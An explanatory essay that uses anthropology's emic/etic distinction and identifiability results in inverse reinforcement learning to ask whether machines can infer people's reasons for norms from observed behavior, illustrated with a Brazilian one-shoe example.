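# Can learning from observed behavior recover the reasons people hold their norms?

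## What does it mean to know a norm from the inside or from the outside?

Anthropologists distinguish two ways of describing what people do. An emic account uses the distinctions that matter to the participants, whether or not they can state them. An etic account uses categories that the observer chose, which the participants need not recognize. The American linguist Kenneth Pike coined both words in 1954, and anthropologists argued over them for most of the next four decades. The argument bears on machines that learn from human behavior, because their designers often start where a foreign observer starts, with a record of what people did and no account of why.

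*History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction* (Harris, 1976) gives a small example of how inferring people's reasons from their behavior can go wrong. During fieldwork in a Brazilian town, Harris noticed that some children came to school or the weekly market wearing only one shoe or sandal. They did so because siblings were sharing a pair, which was an important saving for a poor household. From the behavior alone, a reasonable guess was that the children liked going barefoot and so preferred one shoe to two, but when Harris asked, they and their parents said that two were better.

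Harris was right about the shoes but inferred the wrong aim from them, and so got the children's preference backwards.

### From speech sounds to conduct

Pike took the two words from the study of speech. In phonetics, linguists describe sounds by how the body produces them and what acoustic waves result, using one notation for all languages. In phonemics, they work out which differences in sound speakers of a particular language use to tell words apart. English speakers hear "rip" and "lip" as different words, so r and l are separate phonemes in English. But a Scot and a Londoner pronounce the r in "great" differently and still say the same word, as Mostowlansky and Rota (2020) point out in *Emic and etic*, an encyclopedia entry on the history of the terms. An instrument would register a difference in both cases. To learn which difference changes the word, a linguist has to swap the sounds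 and find out whether a native speaker hears a new word.

This kind of inquiry needs less shared language than one might expect. In 1935 Pike went to live with Mixtec people in southern Mexico as a member of the Summer Institute of Linguistics, a Christian organization whose members translate the Bible into lesser-known languages. His former student Thomas Headland (2004) recalls in *Kenneth Lee Pike* that Pike and the Mixtecs had no common language, so he learned theirs without a translator and later taught thousands of students to learn languages this way.

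In 1954 Pike proposed to study speech and all other behavior as a single whole. He formed the terms "etic" and "emic" by dropping "phon-" from "phonetic" and "phonemic". One of his illustrations concerns two identical statements on the floor of a parliament. One speaker wants to promote a bill, and the other wants to filibuster it by using up the time for passing it. A transcript contains the same words twice, but the two speakers have done different things. The statements are therefore etically the same but emically different, the reverse of the two ways of saying "great".

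Norms often apply to the emic unit. If a parliament forbids filibusters, only one of the two speakers has broken the rule, and an observer with the transcript alone cannot tell which.

### What counts as an emic finding

Under Pike's working test, two units differ etically when instruments can show a difference, and emically only when people acting within the system respond to them differently. Harris thought the emic half was too loose. Suppose the townspeople scolded a child wearing one shoe and ignored a child wearing two. They would be responding differently, as Pike's emic test requires, but an observer could note this without speaking to anyone. For Harris, the distinction would still be etic, because it came from watching people in the natural course of events.

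Harris therefore defined the terms by method. An emic finding requires elicitation, an actual or possible exchange in which the observer gets participants to say which things count as the same, what is appropriate, and why. It is good to the extent that it captures how the participants themselves organize the matter. An etic finding does not logically depend on such an exchange. In the Brazilian town, elicitation would mean asking whether wearing one shoe and wearing two are the same act with the same purpose, and whether either is proper for a child walking to school.

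Harris's definition specifies which evidence makes a finding emic, but leaves open how often an inference from behavior alone would reach the same answer. Harris granted that an observer can always infer what people think from etic data, and warned only that strangers who do so tend to project their own ideas. The one-shoe story supports the warning, but it is a single anecdote about a quick guess. An observer who had followed the children home and seen a brother and sister with one shoe each from the same pair might well have guessed right.

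A rule can be emic without being said aloud, though the term is often misread as requiring this. English speakers release the first p in "paper", but not the second, with a puff of air, yet they treat the two as one sound. A linguist cannot establish this by relying on speakers' conscious analysis of their own speech. Participants may likewise follow rules of conduct that they have never put into words, and an observer can reconstruct these rules from their answers.

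Conversely, plenty of talk is etic material. Harris drew on videotapes of New York households in which observers had logged every "request", a category they defined by grammar and tone of voice. On one tape, a mother tells her eight-year-old son twelve times in 34 minutes, in varying words, to leave the dog alone. Her words are clear, but we can't tell whether she expected him to obey, since she could have put the dog in another room. She may have wanted only to show disapproval. The boy may have thought she wasn't serious, or he may have taken her seriously and rejected her authority. In the households studied, people ignored requests about one and a half times as often as they complied. So even with a complete record of what everyone said, an observer would still be unsure whether that home had a rule about the dog.

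Harris preferred etic research but rejected any ranking of emic and etic accounts as more or less real, so it is also a misreading to take "etic" to mean "true" and "emic" to mean "what the locals believe". His example was a disagreement between two anthropologists about households on Truk, an island group in the Pacific. John Fischer looked at married men who lived with their fathers and classified the pattern as patrilocal, meaning residence with the husband's father. Ward Goodenough classified the same pattern as avunculocal, meaning residence with the mother's brother, although the mother's brother lived elsewhere. He reasoned that the Trukese, who traced descent through women, could not by their own principles be practicing patrilocal residence. Neither anthropologist had miscounted, and Harris considered Fischer's view at least as workable because residence on Truk was changing. Participants'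 categories can lag behind their behavior, and their explanations can also differ from it, as Harris later argued about farmers and their calves in southern India.

"Emic" and "etic" describe kinds of description, and both insiders and outsiders can give either kind. A townsperson who tells an anthropologist how many people attended a meeting, and at what hour, is giving an etic description, because the answer uses the anthropologist's categories. An anthropologist who works out what the meeting was for, in the town's own terms, is giving an emic one.

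### A stepping stone or a destination

Pike and Harris disagreed most sharply about the purpose of etic description. Pike saw it as a starting point for emic description. A linguist studying an unknown language has to begin with a general list of possible sounds, then correct it until it matches the contrasts that speakers use. Pike expected students of behavior to refine their etic descriptions in the same way until emic ones had replaced them, though he doubted that anyone would fully achieve this in practice. For example, an observer might begin by recording that a family eats together in the morning. The family can call this meal breakfast only because their culture supplies the category.

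Harris wanted etic description for its own sake. His theory, cultural materialism, explained social life by economic, biological and environmental conditions. He held that much of what happens in a society is unintended, so an account limited to what people mean by their acts would miss it. He thought etic analysis should lead to etic patterns, and that the researcher should also explain where the etic and emic descriptions agree and where they differ.

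Pike and Harris debated the question in Phoenix in 1988, at the annual meeting of the American Anthropological Association. Headland, who moderated, describes a vigorous but cordial debate that lasted four and a half hours before 600 anthropologists. Pike's most awkward point for Harris was that scholars also grow up in a language and a discipline, and may not notice how local their own point of view is. If so, the categories they bring to the field are also an emic view, the scientific community's.

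Harris had faced a version of this objection in 1976, when he conceded that it had a grain of truth but mocked it as a repeat of Bishop Berkeley's view that nothing exists outside minds. By the time of the debate, he had a better answer. According to Mostowlansky and Rota, he replied that scientists' categories are special because scientists judge them by whether they help build a general, comparative science of society, and keep or drop them according to how well the resulting theories predict.

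That reply seems right, but it limits what etic categories can show. If they are justified by how well they predict, their success doesn't show that the participants would recognize them. Pike's point also still matters in practice, because whoever chooses the categories decides in advance which differences the study can find. If Harris's notebook had only had columns for age, place and number of shoes, he could not have recorded that a pair was shared.

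Anthropologists' interest in the distinction declined after the debate. Mostowlansky and Rota report that anthropologists have largely stopped using "etic" since the 1990s, that many still use "emic" loosely for the views of the people they study, and that the pair no longer has a clear definition in the social sciences. Harris's definition by method is the most useful one for a question about evidence, because it specifies what an observer must do before claiming to know the inside view. Using it doesn't require accepting cultural materialism.

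### Norms, and three things people call their reason

A norm is a shared standard of what one must, may or must not do, which members of a group expect one another to follow. Wearing one shoe is not a norm merely because many children do it. But suppose, beyond what Harris reported, that the town's parents and teachers all accept that a child may come to class in one shoe, and would expect anyone who objected to back down. The town would then have a norm that permits wearing one shoe.

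The "reason" for this norm could mean its rationale, its function or its justification. Its rationale, or held reason, is the consideration that participants themselves treat as the point of the norm. Parents might say that it lets brothers and sisters share a pair of shoes. Its function is an effect that helps to explain why the norm persists, even if nobody in town has ever thought of it. For example, the allowance might keep poor children enrolled, and their numbers might keep the school open, so that there is still a classroom for the norm to apply in. A justification is a consideration that would make the norm a good one whether or not anyone holds it for that reason. A visiting philosopher might argue that no child should lose an education for lack of a shoe.

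The same consideration can play all of these parts, so people easily confuse them. But it can also play one part without the others. If a shared pair of shoes wore out twice as fast, sharing might save no money, yet saving money would still be the parents' sincere, though mistaken, rationale. An observer who reported the true cost of shoes would correct their economics without learning anything new about why they hold the norm.

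Rationales belong to the emic (insider's) account of a norm. Observers can usually look for the norm's functions by etic (outsider's) means, by comparing towns that have the norm with towns that lack it. Finding a justification takes moral argument, because a justification does not describe the town.

A learner can also know a group's distinctions without knowing any rationale for them. English speakers distinguish r from l, for example, but no one has a reason for doing so. A learner could therefore sort permitted from forbidden acts just as a group's members do and still have no idea what they take the norm's point to be. Recovering the reasons people hold a norm means recovering their rationale, not just the norm's function or a good justification for it.

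### Machines in the observer's position

Engineers who want a machine to learn from conduct represent that conduct mainly with policies and reward functions. A policy is a rule that specifies which action an agent takes in each situation. A reward function assigns numerical scores to situations and actions, and the agent is modeled as trying to maximize its score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, as *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) explains, the agent receives the reward as a signal and learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible over time.

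In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), researchers use observed behavior to infer a reward function that would make the behavior look optimal. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) distinguishes this from imitation learning, which aims to replicate an expert's actions.

In norm learning, researchers infer a group's obligations and prohibitions from what its members do and what they punish. This gives them a set of rules, such as a ban on smoking indoors, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would give them a score.

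In preference modeling, researchers train a model on people's choices between alternatives, often two chatbot answers, to predict which one people will prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of such choices as a stand-in for values to revealed preference theory, in which economists infer what people want from what they choose.

*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) proposes that AI use IRL to learn a culture's values, which anthropologists also study, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar aim. Neither paper appears to describe its methods as emic or etic, and applying Pike's terms to IRL, norm learning and preference models is an analytical device, not established usage. The papers closest to this usage address somewhat different topics. *Not What, But How* (2026), a framework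 for auditing language models' answers, cites the book that came out of the Phoenix debate. *Culture in the Code* (2026) applies the idea of thick description to AI. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle illustrated this idea with a contracting eyelid. The same movement may be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink, and only a description that includes intention and social meaning can distinguish them.

IRL is etic by Harris's test, because nobody asks the people observed anything. A child wearing one shoe is as consistent with a reward for bare feet as with a reward for household savings. Pike's remark about observers also applies, since an engineer usually chooses which features of a situation the reward function can depend on. If the engineer leaves out siblings, IRL cannot recover the families' reason, however many children the engineer observes.

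Pike's and Harris's definitions classify norm learning from sanctions differently. A scolding meets Pike's test because it is a response from someone acting within the system, and it carries more information about what people expect of one another than the scolded act alone. For Harris it remains etic, because an observer can record it from a distance.

Preference models are the hardest to classify as inside or outside knowledge. Asking people to compare two answers is a form of elicitation, much like a linguist asking whether "rip" and "lip" are the same word. But if a developer asks which answer is more "helpful", the developer's category frames the reply from the outside. The choice alone also doesn't reveal why the person made it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative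 about all of these but not identical to any of them.

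## Why do several aims fit the same behavior?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) turns a guess like the one about the one-shoe children into a calculation. We can then locate the error and work out how much uncertainty would remain if the observer made no error. In IRL, an "aim" is a reward function.

### From actions back to rewards

An IRL problem is built on a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making. The model has a set of states, which are the situations an agent can be in, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to another. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

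A reward function and these ingredients are enough to calculate Q(s,a), the total discounted reward an agent can expect from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. Q combines the action's immediate reward with the rewards that follow from it. Most of the difficulty in inferring aims from behavior arises because behavior depends on this total, while an observer wants to know its parts.

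The observer also has to assume a link between rewards and actions, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call a behavioral model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the simplest model, people always choose an action with the highest Q. Another model, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes by making the probability of each action proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). When β is large, people almost always choose the best action, and when β is near zero, they choose almost at random. If β = 1 and one action's Q is 1 higher than another's, people choose the higher-Q action about 2.7 times as often.

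A third common model adds a bonus for unpredictability to the reward. Skalse and Abate defend it with the example of a traveler choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with connections. Someone who sometimes misses trains may sensibly take the direct one, even though a traveler who never made mistakes would take the faster route.

The observer uses the behavioral model to calculate how likely the recorded actions would be under each candidate reward function, and favors the candidates that make those actions likely.

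Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for inferring a reward from observed behavior. They first characterized the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal, then offered ways to choose among them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal behavior reveals the costs that a controller is minimizing.

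A reward that is the same for every action in every state fits any behavior, because it makes every action optimal. Such a reward is useless, so researchers have to add a criterion that rules it out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does so partly by choosing the reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a policy that the researcher knows or assumes to be much worse. This is a sensible way to get a usable reward, but it gives no evidence that the demonstrators had that reward in mind.

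### One shoe, two accounts

Two accounts, with made-up numbers, could each explain why children in the Brazilian town wear one shoe. In Account A, a child likes bare feet and gets 1 point for each one, but loses 3 points for wearing no shoes, perhaps because the teacher would object. In Account B, a child gets 1 point for each shoe worn, but has only one because a sibling is wearing the other.

| Shoes worn | Score in Account A | Score in Account B |
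|---|---|---|
| None | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 0 | 2, but no second shoe is available |

Account A is that the child prefers to wear one shoe, and Account B is that the child would wear two but has only one. Both predict that the child will wear one shoe. If somebody gave every child a pair, Account A would still predict one shoe, while Account B would predict two. An observer who settles on Account A has mistaken a lack of shoes for a preference.

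Watching more children makes this mistake worse. Suppose the observer believes that every child owns a pair, starts out thinking the two accounts equally likely, and assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. Under Account A, a child with a free choice would wear one shoe about 67% of the time. Under Account B, the figure would be about 24%, since most children would wear two. Each child seen wearing one shoe therefore multiplies the odds in favor of Account A by about 2.7. After ten such children the odds are more than 20,000 to 1, and the observer is almost certain of the wrong account despite using the right formula.

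Suppose the observer learns that each child has only one shoe available. The children are then choosing between one shoe and none, and they would choose one about 88% of the time under Account A and 73% under Account B, so Account B is not the better explanation. Even that small difference depends on how much I assumed each shoe matters.

If each shoe earns 2 points in Account B instead of 1, that account also gives 88%. The scores for no shoe and one shoe are −1 and 1 in Account A, and 0 and 2 in Account B. These differ only by a constant, so correcting the list of options has replaced a confident mistake with a tie, which observing more one-shoe children could not break.

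*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error in general. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

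They then simulated people and robots on small grids containing lava and a goal, and varied which routes the person could take and which the robot assumed were available. The median loss was zero for every type of mismatch, because the robot's wrong beliefs often didn't change what it did, but some losses were very large. The worst cases came when the person couldn't take the best route and the person's actual options and the robot's assumed options each included a route missing from the other. In the most extreme case, the person takes the route that is worst under the true reward among those the robot assumes were available, so the robot learns roughly the opposite of the truth.

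The shoe example can produce this pattern. Suppose Account B is true, but the observer wrongly believes that the school forbids bare feet and that every child owns a pair of shoes. The observer then thinks the children can only choose between wearing one shoe and wearing two, so they seem to choose the worse option every time.

The robot can detect some mismatches. If a person does something the robot had thought impossible, its list of the person's options must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on a safe policy. The robot gets no such warning in the one-shoe case, because its list already includes one shoe.

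### Ambiguities that survive perfect observation

Suppose the observer knows every option, the transition probabilities, γ and the correct behavioral model, and can watch for as long as necessary. Several changes to the reward would still not affect the behavior.

The simplest way to change rewards without changing behavior is to add a constant. If every step earns 5 extra points, the differences between actions stay the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also doesn't change the behavior of agents who always choose the best action, since the best action stays the best. It does change the behavior of Boltzmann-rational agents with a fixed β, because doubling the rewards doubles the gaps in value between actions and makes mistakes rarer. An observer can use this to recover the scale of the rewards only if they already know β.

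The most troublesome change is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward R with

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the state it enters. Entering a state earns a bonus of γΦ(s′). Leaving it one step later costs Φ(s′), which discounting reduces to γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. All that remains is a term for the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does.

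An invented example shows how much this can change the apparent aim. A child can walk straight to school, which earns 0.5, or first stop at an aunt's house to pick up a shoe. The stop earns 0, and walking from there to school with the shoe earns 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the route through the aunt's house is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than 0.5, so the child takes it.

Now let Φ be 10 at the aunt's house and 0 everywhere else. The reward for arriving there rises from 0 to 9, and the reward for walking on to school falls from 1 to −9. The route is worth 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, as before. Under the original reward, the child puts up with a detour for the sake of a shoe, while under the new one, the child loves visiting the aunt and hates leaving for school. The child would give very different reasons in the two cases but take the same route every morning.

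### How much one environment leaves open

Cao and colleagues worked out the full extent of this ambiguity for agents whose reward includes a bonus for unpredictability. Let λ be the weight of that bonus, π(a|s) the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and V(s) the value of being in state s, counting everything that will follow. Such an agent's policy satisfies

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

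Here Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γE[V(s′)], the discounted average value of the next state. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

An observer can estimate the policy π and the transition probabilities by counting how often people take each action and what follows, but the value function V is unobservable. Cao and colleagues proved that replacing V with any function v gives a reward that produces exactly the same policy, and that no other rewards produce it.

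Several aims fit the same behavior because the reward function has more unknowns than the behavior can determine. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so n numbers remain free. In a model of village life with 100 situations and five actions in each, the reward has 500 unknowns, and perfect knowledge of the villagers' behavior would determine only 400 of them.

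Choosing v amounts to choosing which acts count as means and which as ends. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is just λ log π(a|s), so the most common acts score highest only because they are common, which explains nothing about people's aims. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) found in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such rewards could merely encourage imitation and fail when the environment changed. If v is instead very high at the aunt's house, the visit becomes a chore that the child accepts for what follows. An observer can't tell from behavior in one environment whether people value an act for itself or for what it leads to.

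Later work has confirmed and extended this limit. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a policy depends only on differences in value between actions in the same state, so raising the value of every action equally doesn't change behavior. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for much more general sets of states and actions, and adds that the reward is also free to vary wherever the agent never goes. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), economists who study sequences of choices found the same limit. The note stresses that the limit comes from the model rather than from any particular way of estimating rewards, so a better algorithm won't remove it.

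According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), many researchers have therefore stopped looking for a single reward and instead try to learn the entire set of rewards that fit the observed behavior. The paper adds that the problem gets harder if people's rewards change over time, because a new ambiguity can enter at every step.

The aims of perfectly rational people would be even harder to infer, because someone who always takes the best action never reveals how the other actions rank. If a child with a free choice always wears one shoe, the observer learns that one is best, but not whether two are better than none. If the school then banned wearing only one shoe, the observer couldn't predict which of the two the child would choose. Occasional lapses help the observer, because a Boltzmann-rational child chooses the second-best option more often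 than the worst.

### When the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity isn't a problem for someone who only wants to reproduce the behavior. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) distinguish how ambiguous the data are from how much ambiguity is acceptable for a particular use. If all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use, the learner can pick any of them. A robot that took over the child's errand, with the same houses, paths and γ, would stop at the aunt's house under either reward.

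The guarantee is stronger for Boltzmann-rational agents. Skalse and Abate show that all the rewards that fit such an agent's behavior rank all possible policies in that environment the same way, rather than only sharing the same best policy. The guarantee requires the behavioral model to be correct, which they consider unrealistic for humans.

It also stops holding when the environment changes, or when the agent becomes more or less patient. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.95 in the aunt example, the detour is worth 0.95 under the original reward, so the child still makes it. Under the reshaped reward, the detour is worth 9 − 0.95 × 9 = 0.45, less than the 0.5 for going straight to school, so the child skips it. The choice changes because the hated walk from the aunt's house counts for slightly more.

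Changes in where actions lead can cause similar problems. Fu and colleagues consider a learner that stores a score for each state and action without recording the state that follows. In the aunt example, the reshaped score for taking the aunt's path from home would be 9. If roadworks divert this path straight to school, the child no longer gets a shoe, so under the original reward the path earns nothing and the ordinary route is better. But the stored score is still 9, and the penalty for leaving the aunt's house, which used to cancel it, no longer applies because the child never goes there. A robot using this score would take the diverted path every day.

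Recording the next state fixes this problem but introduces another. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid where an agent that tries to step right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward might give 1 point for each of these outcomes. Another might take away 1 point for landing directly to the right and give 2 points for landing on either diagonal. Both average 1 point, so they give the agent the same incentive to step right on the slippery grid. If the agent always landed where it aimed, the first reward would still give 1 point for stepping right, but the second would take 1 point away.

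Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the data can make essentially any behavior optimal. Skalse and Abate add that even a very small difference removes the guarantee. These worst-case results assume that the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. They show that some fitting rewards would fail badly, but not that a sensible algorithm would choose one of them.

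Stronger assumptions can restore the guarantee. Fu and colleagues show that if the true reward depends only on the agent's current state, and the environment meets a technical condition, a learner restricted to such rewards can find one that works under any transition probabilities. This assumption about rewards may suit a robot that has to reach a location, but it suits norms less well because many norms concern the act itself. People who think it wrong to lie may object to a lie even if it leaves everyone in the same state as the truth would have, and a reward that depends only on states cannot represent that objection.

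Economists have long had a practical reason to care about the difference. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that models fitted to people's past decisions become unreliable when a government changes its policy, because people then decide differently. Predicting the effect of the change requires knowing what people were trying to achieve. A charity deciding whether to send shoes to the Brazilian town would face the same problem. Accounts A and B describe the children's current behavior equally well, but only Account B gives the charity a reason to expect them to wear the second shoe.

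## Can more situations or a preference for simplicity settle which aim is right?

Watching people in a second situation can answer questions that no amount of watching in the first would answer. Suppose the child who usually stops at the aunt's house finds both shoes at home one morning. A child who only wanted the shoe will walk straight to school, but a child who loves the aunt will still visit her.

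### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. An observer can recover a reward function up to a constant if people who share it act under two different discount factors, or in two environments where the same actions lead to sufficiently different outcomes.

The aunt example shows how this works with discount factors. Suppose the observer is unsure only about x, the value of Φ at the aunt's house. Stopping there earns 0.9x, and walking on to school earns 1 − x. For a child with γ = 0.9, x cancels out of the detour's total value, as before. For a more patient sibling with γ = 0.95, the detour is worth 0.9x + 0.95(1 − x) = 0.95 − 0.05x, which depends on x. If λ = 1, the sibling makes the detour on about 61% of mornings when x = 0 and about 49% when x = 10, so the observer can work out x from how often the sibling makes the detour.

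For the general case, recall that behavior in one environment fixes the reward except for a free function v, with one unknown number per situation. The reward has to be the same in both environments, so

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

In the village with 100 situations and five actions in each, this gives 500 equations for 200 unknowns. The two environments have to differ, because if they were identical, any v₁ = v₂ would satisfy all the equations. If they differ only slightly, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the reward. In the aunt example, distinguishing x = 0 from x = 1 requires detecting a difference of about one percentage point in how often the sibling makes the detour.

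The observer still has to know where actions lead, how much people discount the future, and how noisy their choices are. The reward function also has to stay the same across situations, which is hard to ensure when studying norms. An observer might compare a poor town with a rich one to learn why children wear one shoe, but growing up with money may have changed what parents in the rich town want.

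Economists have often lacked a second environment to observe. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, call experiments that vary people's environment a luxury. A common substitute is to assume the reward of one action in every situation, for example that quitting always earns 0. In the village, this assumption would supply the 100 missing numbers. If the assumed values are wrong, the model will still fit the observed behavior perfectly, but it may mispredict what people do after a change.

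Economists also commonly assume that people's beliefs about where their actions lead are correct, which Rawat and Rust describe as a strong assumption. If a child visits the aunt in the mistaken belief that she has a shoe to lend, an observer who makes this assumption will conclude that the child enjoys the visit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's beliefs about the world as a further unknown that behavior only partly reveals, which limits what an observer can predict in new situations.

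### When the observer doesn't know how rational people are

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows how rational the person is. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything that happens between wanting and acting, including skill, mistakes and biases. The observer knows the policy π and looks for pairs with p(R) = π.

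Every reward function R belongs to at least one planner-reward pair that produces the person's policy π, because a planner p that produces π whatever the reward is gives p(R) = π. Watching people in more situations doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, are available for any policy. Applied to the one-shoe children, they are:

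| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The child wants nothing and wears one shoe anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the child does, 0 for anything else | The child wants exactly what the child does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the child does, 0 for anything else | The child always does the most disliked thing |

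The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with a minus sign on both the planner and the reward, and the two signs cancel. Any sensible pair also has a double negative like this. In Account B, the child wants to wear more shoes and acts sensibly, so they put on every shoe they can find. The child in its double negative does the same, because they want to wear fewer shoes but reliably act against that wish.

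If a machine tries to help people on the basis of the wrong pair, its mistakes can be about as bad as mistakes get. A policy's regret under a reward function is the gap between the total reward it earns and the total that the best policy would earn. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2017. Whatever policy π the machine follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

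Some reward function gives the machine at least half the largest possible regret, because the candidates include every reward function and its exact opposite. The better the machine's policy does under the reward function that allows the largest regret, the worse it does under the opposite one. The two regrets add up to at least the maximum, so one of them must be at least half the maximum.

For example, suppose a charity can buy shoes for the children or persuade the school to accept bare feet. The children value one plan at 1 and the other at −1, but the charity can't tell which is which. The wrong plan is worth 2 less than the right one. Tossing a coin has an expected value of 0, which is 1 less than the right plan, and no strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss.

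The bound describes the worst case over all conceivable rewards, so it doesn't show that a machine would usually do so badly. It would matter much less if the observer had grounds for dismissing absurd explanations.

### Why simplicity doesn't choose the right pair

Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems because they show that no method can succeed without assumptions about the problem. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

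If a pair fits, running p on R produces π, so the pair's shortest program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each degenerate pair needs only π and a few extra instructions, such as "ignore the reward" or "give one point for doing what π does", so the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest that fit.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for "reasonable" programming languages, those that can express the extra instructions briefly. The result can't hold for every language, because someone could design one in which the program for the true pair is the single character "0". Under the same condition, they prove that a pair and its double negative have nearly the same complexity, so a preference for simplicity is little help in telling children who want shoes from children who hate them.

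Even a small difference in complexity could matter in practice. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program, so an explanation ten bits shorter is about 1,000 times as probable. Two extra minus signs might add several bits, which would favor the sensible pair. But a different programming language could reverse the advantage, and the choice of language is a poor reason to prefer one account of what children like.

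Their stronger claim is that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so preferring simplicity leads to the wrong answer. They offer this as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include that difference. If the conjecture is false, the sensible pair ties with the degenerate ones, and a preference for simplicity still doesn't select it.

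A defender of Occam's razor could reply that the shortest program for computing what people do probably works by representing their aims and their habits of thought. The degenerate pairs would then contain a sensible pair inside their copy of π, where an observer could look for it. Armstrong and Mindermann would doubt this, because they think separating aims from mistakes requires information that the policy doesn't contain. They cite a 1984 study in which the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. I find the reply more promising than they do, but nobody has shown that the shortest program has this structure.

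Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Limiting only the reward's complexity fails because a zero reward is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because a greedy planner is very simple. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others could still meet the requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count running time, and sketch a proof that similar results hold.

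### Does the argument leave out human psychology?

In the argument, the observer has only the policy to learn from. The policy already includes what people would do in a laboratory, so more behavioral experiments wouldn't change the conclusion. Evidence about how people arrive at their choices might change it.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob, who has been betting confidently, can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards. Alice may call because she wants the money and is relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may call because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If we could read the algorithm in Alice's head, we could see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from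 Bob's manner.

This works only if we interpret the parts of her algorithm correctly. A variable labeled "card estimate" might not estimate anything about cards, and the parts of a brain have no labels. The simplicity argument depends on leaving out evidence about mechanisms, which could rule out an indifferent planner, for example by showing that Alice compares the likely results of calling and folding before she acts. The observer would still need an assumption to decide which brain states count as wanting something, but that assumption could use much more than the length of a program.

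### Assuming that people are nearly rational

The most common reply is to assume that people roughly pursue their own aims. This excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners but not the greedy pair, because a child who is rewarded for whatever they do is perfectly rational. However, that reward has to change whenever the child's behavior does, so Cao and colleagues' assumption that the reward is constant across environments would exclude this pair.

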